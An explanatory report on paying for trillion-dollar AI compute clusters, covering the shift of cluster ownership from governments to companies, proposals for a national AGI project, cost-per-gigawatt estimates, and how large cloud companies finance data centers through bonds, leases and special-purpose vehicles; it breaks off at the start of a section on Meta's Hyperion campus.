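# Paying for trillion-dollar AI clusters with public appropriations or private capital

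## AI computing and who has paid for it

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips, networked on one campus to work on a single task. Companies and governments build clusters to train AI models and then run them for users. The largest now cost tens of billions of dollars each, and some companies have announced building programmes in the hundreds of billions. A company can raise that money from its profits, shareholders and lenders, while a government needs an appropriation, a law that allows it to spend a stated sum on a stated purpose. As late as 2019, governments owned most of the largest machines of this kind, but companies own the largest today. Since 2024, a few influential advocates in the United States have argued for renewed government involvement, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

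### What a cluster is for

In AI, *compute* means both processing capacity and the chips that supply it, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia and custom designs such as Google's TPUs. Running an AI model consists largely of simple multiplications, and these chips do enormous numbers of them at the same time. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in units of one popular Nvidia model, the H100. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, divides a chip's peak speed in low-precision arithmetic by that of the H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

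Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, a little at a time, as large amounts of text and other data pass through it. Each chip takes part of the data or part of the model, and the chips must combine their results after every small step before starting the next. Chips that exchange data this often need very fast links, which is the main reason for putting them on one site. Training takes many chips because the job is so large. Work that 100,000 chips finish in three months would take a single chip about 25,000 years.

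Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the compute used to train notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Chips have improved far more slowly, so developers have also used more chips and trained for longer. In the leading machines, performance per chip and the number of chips each grew about 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2025. The largest company-owned machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, partly because developers run many experiments before the final training run and need a great deal of compute to serve popular models to millions of people.

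Owners usually state the size of a site in electrical power, because power is often the hardest thing to get. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI compares it with the needs of a mid-sized city such as San Diego. In Epoch AI's late-2026 count, the largest known AI data center by this measure is Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where the computing equipment alone can draw 1,037 MW. Cooling and other overheads typically add another 20 to 50%. Power is also the most likely reason for companies to eventually move away from single-site clusters. Pilz and colleagues expect them to spread training runs over several campuses, as Google and OpenAI have reportedly done already.

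A cluster sits in one place, while a *fleet* is all the AI chips that one owner or user has across every site. Google owns the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company, which develops ChatGPT, has access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, but OpenAI rents nearly all of that capacity.

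OpenAI rents computing mostly from larger or more specialised firms. The biggest of these are *hyperscalers*, the leading cloud and data center companies. In the United States, they are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Their spending on chips, buildings and power equipment is *capital expenditure*, money for assets that last for years, as opposed to running costs such as wages.

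### How ownership passed to companies

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI supercomputers. The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the Top500 list, depends on owners volunteering their results, and cloud companies have little reason to do so. Pilz and colleagues therefore built their own dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. They ran automated web searches over consecutive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract system names and chip counts, and checked the candidates by hand. To qualify, a system had to sit on one contiguous campus and reach at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time it started up.

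Their list of successive leaders gives the history in brief.

| Date | Leading system | Owner | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | Oak Ridge National Laboratory (US government) | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese public research body | unknown | unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory (US government) | 40 MW | $600 million |
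| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Across the whole dataset, companies owned less than 40% of total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The public share, which includes universities as well as governments, fell from about 60% to about 15%. The small remainder had owners from both sectors or belonged to private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

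Governments kept buying clusters, but private capacity grew faster. By Epoch AI's figures, total public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, and private capacity by 2.7. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in what the machines are for. Public machines such as Summit served scientists in many disciplines, on budgets that rose slowly. In the early 2020s companies found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had commercial uses, and investment rose. Better machines produced more capable models, which drew more users and more investment. Governments also tend to build a handful of systems for research, whereas a large technology company may build dozens to train models and serve customers.

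By 2025, companies had come to spend far more than governments on a single AI supercomputer. The most expensive government projects, Frontier and El Capitan (the latter at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California), cost about $600 million each. Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's performance, though it cost less than a tenth as much. Public buyers often get larger discounts on hardware, which may explain part of this difference. The cost estimates are also rough, and Pilz and colleagues expect theirs to fall within a factor of three of the true cost nine times out of ten.

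The ownership shares are uncertain because the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and covers it unevenly, with about half of Meta's machines and none of Apple's. A single large addition could noticeably change the percentages. However, companies often keep quiet about their supercomputers while governments publicise theirs, so the private share in 2025 was probably higher than 80%. The broad shift to private ownership is too large for the gaps in coverage to explain.

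These figures stop in March 2025, and Epoch AI has since retired the dataset. It now measures ownership by estimating how many AI chips manufacturers have sold and dividing them among buyers. Using this method, Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 71% is not directly comparable with the earlier 80%, because it comes from a different method and includes only those five companies.

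The newer count does not list governments separately, so it has no figure directly comparable to the earlier 15% public share. Indirect evidence suggests that the public share is small. The American national laboratories appear only as one group among the "other" owners. "Sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support in their national interest, made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of the chips. Chinese buyers hold just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips, but this category covers customers in China, not the Chinese state specifically.

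Epoch AI also keeps a database of large AI data centers, built from satellite images and permits, which covered 44% of global AI compute by September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. The largest site by computing capacity has changed several times since August 2024, and in Epoch AI's record it has always belonged to a company: Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta. The current largest, Colossus 2, has the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s. The original Colossus had 200,000 chips of that class when Pilz and colleagues closed their dataset. Costs have also risen. TechSpot reported an Epoch AI estimate of $18 billion for construction at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, although that figure is for a whole site and the $7 billion for Colossus covers only hardware.

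### The call for a national project

A national AI project would be a government-led programme to build the most advanced AI, using compute that the state owns or directs. Two 2024 publications did the most to spread the idea.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, extrapolates from past growth to a single training cluster costing over $1 trillion by about 2030. In a later chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. He expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to follow soon after. He calls his main claim descriptive, not normative, but the chapter also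 argues at length that a government project is the only sane option.

He expects an arrangement looser than nationalization. The cloud companies, the AI developers and the government might form a joint venture through defence contracting, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress, he writes, will "appropriate trillions for chips and power". He gives no more precise figure, and no budget, schedule or division of the cost between taxpayers and investors. As evidence that Congress could act on such a scale, he cites the pandemic of 2020, when it appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of national output, within weeks.

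Aschenbrenner wants a government project because he thinks that a private firm cannot keep its models safe from Chinese espionage, and that no chief executive should have sole control of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He does not argue that private money is short. In the chapter on computing, he writes that companies' willingness to spend does not seem to be the limit, and that power and land are harder to find. One could therefore accept his security argument and still ask why the public should pay for the chips.

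The second statement came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress tasked it with reporting on how trade with China affects national security, according to the Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). It can make recommendations but has no power to spend. The first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report of 19 November 2024 was that Congress establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains.

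Here too the money would have gone largely to companies. The leading AI firms were to receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The Commission named no sum, and Reuters reported that day that it stressed public-private partnership but gave no specific investment strategies. The comparison to the Manhattan Project in its main recommendation is therefore a little misleading about ownership. The wartime government owned the plants that made the bomb material, even where private contractors ran them, and the Commission did not ask for a state-owned equivalent.

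The comparison has persisted nonetheless. In February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) cites the phrase among the nuclear analogies that she thinks are leading AI policy astray. Federal commitments have been much smaller than this language suggests. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), less than a third of the estimate for Prometheus alone.

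It is unclear whether public money could match private money at this scale, or whether a legislature would approve it year after year. Even if it could, it is unclear what the public would get. A government that owns a cluster can decide what runs on it, but one that funds companies under contract has the rights the contract gives it and perhaps few others. Private investors face a similar problem, because often one firm pays for a data center, another owns the chips and a third trains a model on them.

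## What a trillion-dollar cluster costs

A trillion dollars can be the cost of one campus, one company's whole fleet, a multi-year building programme across many sites, or all the data centers a country builds. National totals have passed a trillion dollars, and single programmes have reached hundreds of billions. At 2026 costs, a trillion-dollar campus would draw about 24 GW, roughly nine times as much as the largest AI site now under construction.

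### Four meanings of a trillion dollars

People often repeat an estimate without its original scope. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, forecast about $2.9 trillion of spending through 2028. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* presents this as the capital cost of data centers worldwide, whoever pays for them. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, West (2026) described a Morgan Stanley figure of nearly $3 trillion as spending by "Big Tech" companies. The two categories overlap a good deal, but the worldwide cost also includes data centers that others pay for.

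The consultancy McKinsey has a similar pair of worldwide figures up to 2030: $5.2 trillion for AI computing (Quartz, 2026) and nearly $7 trillion for data centers of every kind (Cleary Gottlieb).

Stargate, OpenAI's venture with Oracle and SoftBank, is smaller than any of these, even though it covers several campuses that will open over a number of years. It had planned about 7 GW by May 2026 at a cost of over $400 billion, according to Quartz, and was aiming for 10 GW.

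Companies rarely publish what a whole fleet cost, but recent prices allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists Meta's Aiken site in November at $4.9 billion for the equivalent of 147,000 H100s, or about $33,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, replacing Google's fleet of about five million H100-equivalents would cost about $170 billion. Replacing all the world's AI chips, about four times as many, would cost about $670 billion. A trillion dollars would therefore buy more computing capacity than Epoch AI counted worldwide. The estimate is crude because Google designs its own chips and probably pays less for them than Meta pays Nvidia.

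In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh estimates American spending on the AI buildout at $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh builds that total from the price of a single campus, which is also the best place to start when pricing a cluster.

### The cost of a gigawatt

Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus draws 200 MW. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth, leaving 167 MW for computing equipment, enough for about 1,170 of Nvidia's GB300 racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and draws as much power as about a hundred homes.

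| Part of the campus | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data center facility | $2.2 billion | 27% |
| Substations, grid connections and other power works | $0.4 billion | 5% |
| IT equipment | $5.6 billion | 68% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | 100% |

Five of these campuses total 1 GW and cost $41 billion, so $1 trillion buys about 24 GW. Van Nieuwerburgh put the installed base of all American data centers, AI and otherwise, at about 50 GW in March 2026.

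The $5.6 billion equipment figure is the least certain of the three. At about $4 million each, the racks come to $4.7 billion, which leaves $0.9 billion to cover the rest of the IT system. An earlier draft reached the same total by assuming that 70% of the campus's capacity would go to GPUs, at $40 million per MW. Because the total didn't change with the method, the rack count may be more of a check on the old number than a fresh estimate.

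Other estimates run from $30 billion to $80 billion per GW. The investment firm Bernstein estimated $35 billion in late 2025, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein put the cost per rack of the slightly older GB200 type at $5.9 million, including $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. That implies almost the same number of racks per GW as in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. His total is higher because he puts equipment at $4.8 million per rack, including networking and storage. His buildings and power works cost slightly less than Bernstein's.

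Nvidia's figures are the highest. The company put the cost at $50–60 billion per GW in 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said $60–80 billion, according to The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*. Nvidia sells most of the equipment, so it has an interest in high estimates, but Bernstein thought the company was probably looking ahead to more expensive generations of chips. Some support for this comes from Foxconn, which assembles servers and estimates $47 billion per GW for data centers with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

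| Estimate | Cost per GW | What $1 trillion buys |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, typical site | about $30 billion | 33 GW |
| Bernstein | $35 billion | 29 GW |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $41 billion | 24 GW |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin chips | $47 billion | 21 GW |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion | 17–20 GW |
| Jensen Huang | $60–80 billion | 13–17 GW |

Part of the spread comes from whether estimates count the power drawn by the whole site or only by the computing equipment. The low figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, is per gigawatt for the whole site, and Epoch AI notes that the cost per gigawatt of server power is higher. Van Nieuwerburgh also counts the whole site. Counting only the computing equipment's power would raise his figure for the same campus to $49 billion per gigawatt.

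These prices don't measure how much computing a gigawatt provides. In Brookings' podcast *The $10 trillion question* (2026), transcribed in Chinese in 许超's *史上最大投资潮*, the interviewer asked Van Nieuwerburgh why his cost estimates did not fall as chips improved. He replied that his model measures data centers in megawatts, not in calculations per second. A better chip does more work per watt, but the newest racks can still cost more, and cheaper computing leads developers to train larger models and users to ask more questions. He assumes the price of a megawatt will rise 4% a year. Pilz and colleagues found that leading systems performed 1.34 times as many calculations per watt each year. If both trends held for five years, a gigawatt would cost about a fifth more and do more than four times the work.

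### The largest campus of 2030

Pilz and colleagues forecast the price of a single campus by starting from Colossus and assuming that hardware cost and power keep growing at the rates seen among the ten leading systems between 2019 and 2025. Hardware cost grows by a factor of 1.9 each year, and power doubles about every 13 months.

Where an owner has not published a price, Pilz and colleagues estimate the starting cost by multiplying the number of chips by the latest known price per chip. They then multiply by 1.64 for the rest of each server, 1.23 for the network connecting the servers, and 0.85 for the discount a large buyer can usually negotiate. Together these factors add about 71% to the price of the bare chips. The estimate excludes the building, the power supply and all running costs, which are treated separately.

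| Date | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2029 | 1.3 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| June 2030 | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

This estimate adds about $10 billion per GW for the facility, or $90 billion in 2030, which brings the whole campus to $290 billion, or $32 billion per GW. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates $41 billion per GW, with $28 billion for equipment instead of $22 billion, and $13 billion for buildings and power works instead of $10 billion.

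Even on this trend, the leading campus of 2030 would cost less than a third of a trillion dollars. If the cost kept growing by a factor of 1.9 each year, it would pass $1 trillion around the middle of 2032.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that cost grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 each year (90% confidence interval), which over five years would put the hardware at about $150 billion to $340 billion in 2030. Their threefold margin of error on the cost of any one system would by itself give a range of about $70 billion to $600 billion. They call the method simplistic and the results rough estimates, and note that using growth rates from company-owned systems alone would give higher values.

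The first two rows of the forecast can be checked against sites now operating, and so far the forecast looks too slow. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus at 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing equipment, while Pilz and colleagues count the whole site. Adding 20% for overheads brings New Carlisle's capacity to about 1.2 GW, which the extrapolation doesn't reach until mid-2027.

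So far, companies have paid about what the trend implied for a site the size of New Carlisle, but they have built it sooner. Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle in May 2026 was $35 billion for 1.1 GW, as reported by Tech Jack Solutions. The June 2027 row has $25 billion of hardware for 1 GW, and adding $10 billion for the facility gives the same total.

The match is only rough. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has also published a figure of 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, which would put that site ahead of New Carlisle. A campus can also serve many users at once. Its owner may never run all of it as a single machine, and the buildings may not share a network.

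A trillion-dollar campus would be built sooner if recent growth continued. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, starting from New Carlisle, the record would reach 24 GW around mid-2030.

Construction plans do not suggest that. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of computing equipment in the second quarter of 2028. With overheads that is about 2.7 GW, not far above the 2 GW in the June 2028 row. Epoch AI has forecast that the campus will cost over $100 billion when complete. A larger project could still appear, because Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has started, but it would have to be far larger than anything now under way, and its developer would have to secure enough power.

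### Aschenbrenner's forecast at today's prices

Aschenbrenner expected his 2030 cluster, at over $1 trillion, to draw about 100 GW.

A trillion dollars would no longer pay for a 100 GW cluster. It works out to $10 billion per GW, slightly less than Van Nieuwerburgh allows for the data center facility, excluding chips. At $41 billion per GW, the cluster would cost $4.1 trillion, or about $5 trillion by 2030 if costs rose by 4% a year from 2025.

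Aschenbrenner wrote "over" $1 trillion, so a higher price does not strictly contradict him, but his dollar and power figures imply campuses of very different sizes. One trillion dollars would pay for a campus of about 24 GW, which would be extraordinary but is within reach of the recent growth trend. His power figure is eleven times the 9 GW that Pilz and colleagues expect for the same year, and four times what a doubling every ten months would produce.

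A government that aimed for his 100 GW would need the trillions of dollars he expected Congress to appropriate, but one that only wanted to match the largest private campus of 2028 might need a little over $100 billion.

### The American buildout

Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion projection covers hundreds of projects with many owners across the US. The spending would average 3.63% of US GDP a year. He based the projection on announced plans, many of which have no funding yet, and he has published three different totals in 2026.

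In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied 200 GW of planned capacity by the price of his model campus and got $8.2 trillion. He treated the 200 GW as an upper limit on what announced plans could add by 2032 and did not include any price increase.

The September draft projects that 183 GW will be completed by 2032 and another 118 GW after that. Its $10.3 trillion estimate includes what developers would spend on the later projects by the end of 2032, as well as the 4% annual rise in costs. Many planned projects have no completion date, and the draft counts only half of their capacity, as EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026) explains.

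The National Bureau of Economic Research lists another version of Van Nieuwerburgh's working paper, dated 5 October. According to EconoTimes, the total in that version is nearly $9 trillion for 188 GW completed by 2032, and neither version explains the change.

The October total appears to exclude projects that run past 2032, which the September total included. If October's 188 GW opened at an even pace over the eight years, with costs starting at $41 billion per GW and rising 4% a year, it would cost about $8.9 trillion. The same calculation for September's 183 GW gives $8.6 trillion, which leaves $1.7 trillion of the September total for early work on the 118 GW that finishes later. This is an inference from the totals, and Van Nieuwerburgh may have changed other assumptions as well.

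If the inference is right, the estimated cost per gigawatt has hardly changed since March, but the list of projects counted has. That list is uncertain for everyone. Based on public statements, The Daily Star puts the capacity in planning at roughly 110 GW, and it doubts that investors can pay for all of it. Using $10.3 trillion as the price of "the AI race" means accepting all of these choices. The figure is certainly the wrong benchmark for a single national cluster, which would cost less than a tenth as much even at $1 trillion.

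### Paying for the chips again

Most of the money spent on an AI campus goes into equipment that its owner will probably want to replace within a few years, whereas a dam or a highway lasts for decades. The purchase price therefore understates the campus's long-term cost.

Equipment that makes up two-thirds of a $1 trillion cluster costs $667 billion. If it lasts five years, replacing it costs the owner an average of $133 billion a year, and a shorter life would raise that figure considerably.

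| Life of the IT equipment | Average replacement cost per year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $222 billion |
| 4 years | $167 billion |
| 5 years | $133 billion |
| 6 years | $111 billion |
| 7 years | $95 billion |

Owners replace chips mainly because newer ones do more work with the same power; the old ones usually still run. At the rate of improvement that Pilz and colleagues measured, a five-year-old system does less than a quarter as much work per watt as a new one. On a campus that cannot get more electricity, old chips take up power that new ones could use better. An owner who wants to stay at the frontier will therefore tend towards the top of the table, while one who only needs steady capacity, say for scientific work or running existing models, could manage with the bottom.

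If the cost of equipment per GW rises by 4% a year, replacing all of it after five years would cost about $810 billion instead of $667 billion, though the owner would get much more computing for the money.

Electricity would add relatively little to the cost of a trillion-dollar campus. Epoch AI models a 1 GW site that pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and whose servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, which implies about $0.6 billion a year for each gigawatt of computing equipment. A trillion-dollar campus would have about 20 GW of computing equipment, so its electricity would cost about $12 billion a year. Foxconn's estimate, reported by Digital Citizen, is much higher, at $1.3 billion a year for a 1 GW facility, or $32 billion a year for the campus. That estimate is equivalent to running the facility at full power all year at about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

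Staff costs are smaller still. Employing 20,000 people on the campus at $150,000 each, a deliberately high guess, would cost $3 billion a year. Power plants and transmission lines could cost far more than either item if the local grid could not supply 24 GW, but Epoch AI assumes in its model that it can.

A private owner also has to earn a return on the money tied up in the site. Epoch AI converts each purchase into equal yearly payments that cover wear and the cost of capital. These payments are 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks, and 13% for the facility. At these rates, a trillion-dollar campus costs about $200 billion a year before electricity. The result again depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. In Epoch AI's model, a site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year in the standard case, about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years,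 and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

A government would not need to earn a commercial return, but it would pay interest on whatever it borrowed and would still have to replace the equipment. If the equipment lasts five years and electricity costs match the lower estimate, keeping a trillion-dollar campus up to date and running would cost almost $150 billion a year, or a second trillion dollars in about seven years.

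## How the large cloud companies finance their data centers

Until recently, the large cloud companies could pay for their data centers with the cash their businesses brought in, but in 2026 their spending has exceeded that cash. They now sell bonds, rent buildings from other owners and set up separate companies that borrow to build for them. These methods have raised hundreds of billions of dollars, but they load individual campuses with debt and make it harder to tell who would lose money if demand for AI fell short.

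### Spending overtakes cash flow

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. He projects over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their operating cash flow (the cash left from everyday business after costs such as wages and electricity) for the first time. The totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

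Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but spent more cash than its business generated. Its operations brought in about $42 billion, and it spent a record $51.4 billion on capital projects, so its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) was minus $9.1 billion. Profit can exceed free cash flow because accountants spread the cost of a chip or a building over the years in which the company will use it, while the company pays for it much sooner. To raise money, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes (a type of bond) and $12.4 billion of stock, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

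Those sales brought in more than four times the shortfall, but Alphabet will need much of the money soon. It has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan of $195–205 billion for the year. If its operating cash flow stays at the third-quarter level, the shortfall in that quarter will be $21–31 billion. The company expects to spend over $300 billion in 2027, according to *Alphabet财报* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% after the results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled to almost $31 billion.

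Meta is under similar pressure. Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, while costs rose 68% and operating profit fell 37% to $13 billion. Gerut (2026) explains in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that AI was only part of the reason, because the company also paid billions of dollars in legal settlements. Meta's capital expenditure nearly doubled over the same year. The company now plans to spend at least $135 billion in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average*, 2026).

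Alphabet and Meta together plan to spend at least $330 billion in 2026, about two-fifths of what Van Nieuwerburgh projects for the five companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle would have to spend roughly $470 billion combined to make up the rest.

### Money spent and money committed

Headlines often confuse capital expenditure, which measures what a company has already bought, with commitments, which are contracts that oblige it to pay at a later date that could be next month or decades away.

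Large technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). In late October, Bloomberg totaled the five hyperscalers' future commitments at more than $3 trillion, consisting of $1.3 trillion in leases that have not started yet and $1.9 trillion in other orders for things like equipment, construction and energy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*).

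Alphabet has the largest commitments. Its quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion extending past 2031, nearly eight times the total a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Meta has over $800 billion in commitments, a little under half of it for data center leases that have not started.

Adding the $3 trillion to the companies' capital expenditure plans would count many of the same chips twice, because an order for chips counts as a commitment until the chips arrive and then as capital expenditure. The leases are also long, and some run for 30 years. If the companies paid the $1.3 trillion in rent evenly over 20 years, it would come to $65 billion a year, less than a tenth of what they are spending on capital projects in 2026.

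The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) notes that Microsoft's figures for purchases and construction in Bloomberg's count date from June, and that the count includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. The count therefore overstates what the companies have promised to spend on data centers. It also leaves out their existing debts and the leases they are already paying for, so it understates what they owe altogether.

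The growth in commitments is easier to interpret than the total. A similar count in July came to about $2.4 trillion for four of the companies, excluding Oracle. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative before the other companies' did, and Oracle does not expect it to be positive again until 2028. Until then, it plans to have suppliers finance some equipment and customers pay in advance, which reduces how much Oracle has to spend at the start of a project.

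### Who lends, and what they can count on

The hyperscalers raise money in several ways, which differ mainly in what the investor can claim if things go wrong.

| Form | Who provides the money | What stands behind it | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | The company itself | Nothing, as there is no loan | The company's shareholders |
| Corporate bonds | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds | The company's general promise to pay | Shareholders, then bondholders |
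| Leases | Developers and property funds, which borrow in turn | The building and the tenant's rent | The landlord, then its lenders |
| Joint ventures | An outside investor that shares ownership | A share of the project's value and income | The partners |
| Special-purpose vehicles | Bondholders and other lenders to the vehicle | The vehicle's assets, its contracts and any guarantee | The vehicle's owners, then its lenders |
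| Private credit | Investment funds and insurers | Usually one project's assets and contracts | The borrower's owners, then the lender |
| Securitization | Buyers of securities backed by many loans or leases | The payments on those loans or leases | Holders of the lowest-ranking securities |

One deal can use several of these forms at once, and the largest ones usually do.

Corporate bonds are the simplest way for large cloud companies to borrow. A bondholder has a claim on the whole company, so one failed data center matters little unless it brings the company down. The Bank of England estimates that these companies' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds sold by companies that rating agencies consider fairly safe (investment grade). Chip manufacturers and data center operators borrow too, and the whole group now sells more bonds than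 the UK government, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

This is far more than Morgan Stanley expected when it forecast $2.9 trillion of investment for 2025 to 2028. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the bank expected about $800 billion of the debt to come from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from structured finance, which includes securitization. On the Bank of England's figures, the hyperscalers will sell 50% more bonds in one year than Morgan Stanley expected over four, though the definitions may not match exactly.

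A hyperscaler can avoid financing a data center itself by signing a long lease with a developer, who builds it and borrows against the rent. These loans commonly cover 70 to 80% of the building's cost, which lenders accept because the tenant has an excellent credit rating. Many AI companies, including OpenAI, had no public rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March, and could not have supported loans of this size alone. They rent from hyperscalers, and so in effect borrow on the hyperscalers' credit. Oracle, for example, is borrowing to build for OpenAI.

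Van Nieuwerburgh cites Moody's figures showing that the hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments by March, including $660 billion that was not on their balance sheets. Accounting rules generally keep a lease off the balance sheet until it starts. Bloomberg's figure for future leases in October was $1.3 trillion, about twice the $660 billion. If the two counts cover the same companies and kinds of lease, off-balance-sheet commitments roughly doubled in well under a year.

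In a joint venture, a hyperscaler shares ownership of a campus with an outside investor. The venture often owns the campus through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. Lawyers try to make the vehicle "bankruptcy-remote", so that the parent company's creditors cannot easily take the vehicle's assets. Likewise, the vehicle's lenders can demand money from the parent only where a contract, such as a lease or guarantee, gives them that right. *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*, a newsletter article by highyieldharry, counted $120 billion of AI infrastructure debt that Oracle, Meta, xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave had moved into such vehicles.

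Much of this money comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or the public bond market. The distinction between private and public debt isn't always clear, though, because some vehicles sell "144A" bonds, which US rules let borrowers offer to large institutions without registering them with the securities regulator. The technology news site The Information cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion for the investment-grade part of the 144A market, compared with $8 trillion for registered bonds. Borrowers sold $615 billion of 144A debt in 2025 and were on course to sell more in 2026.

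Securitization moves the debt further from the original lender. A bank or fund makes loans to several data centers, pools them and sells securities that pay out as the borrowers repay. Holders of the top-ranking securities are paid first, and holders of the lowest-ranking ones take the first losses. This brings in investors who would never lend to a single data center. But a lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check it carefully. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence from the economists Gete and Mercader that some data center mortgages already work this way.

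Investors are also beginning to finance the chips. AI companies could lease GPUs from investors, as airlines have long leased aircraft, but an aircraft keeps its value much longer. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) distinguishes between loans that depend on fixed payments from a customer and loans that depend partly on the price at which the equipment can later be rented or sold. The second kind exposes lenders to a fall in the price of used chips. Hyperscalers have therefore mostly bought the equipment with their own money and used outside debt for the buildings and power supply.

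### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta is financing its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, through a joint venture, a special-purpose vehicle, privately sold bonds and a lease. The campus will have about 2 GW of capacity. Meta (2025) estimated that the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure would cost about $27 billion to develop.

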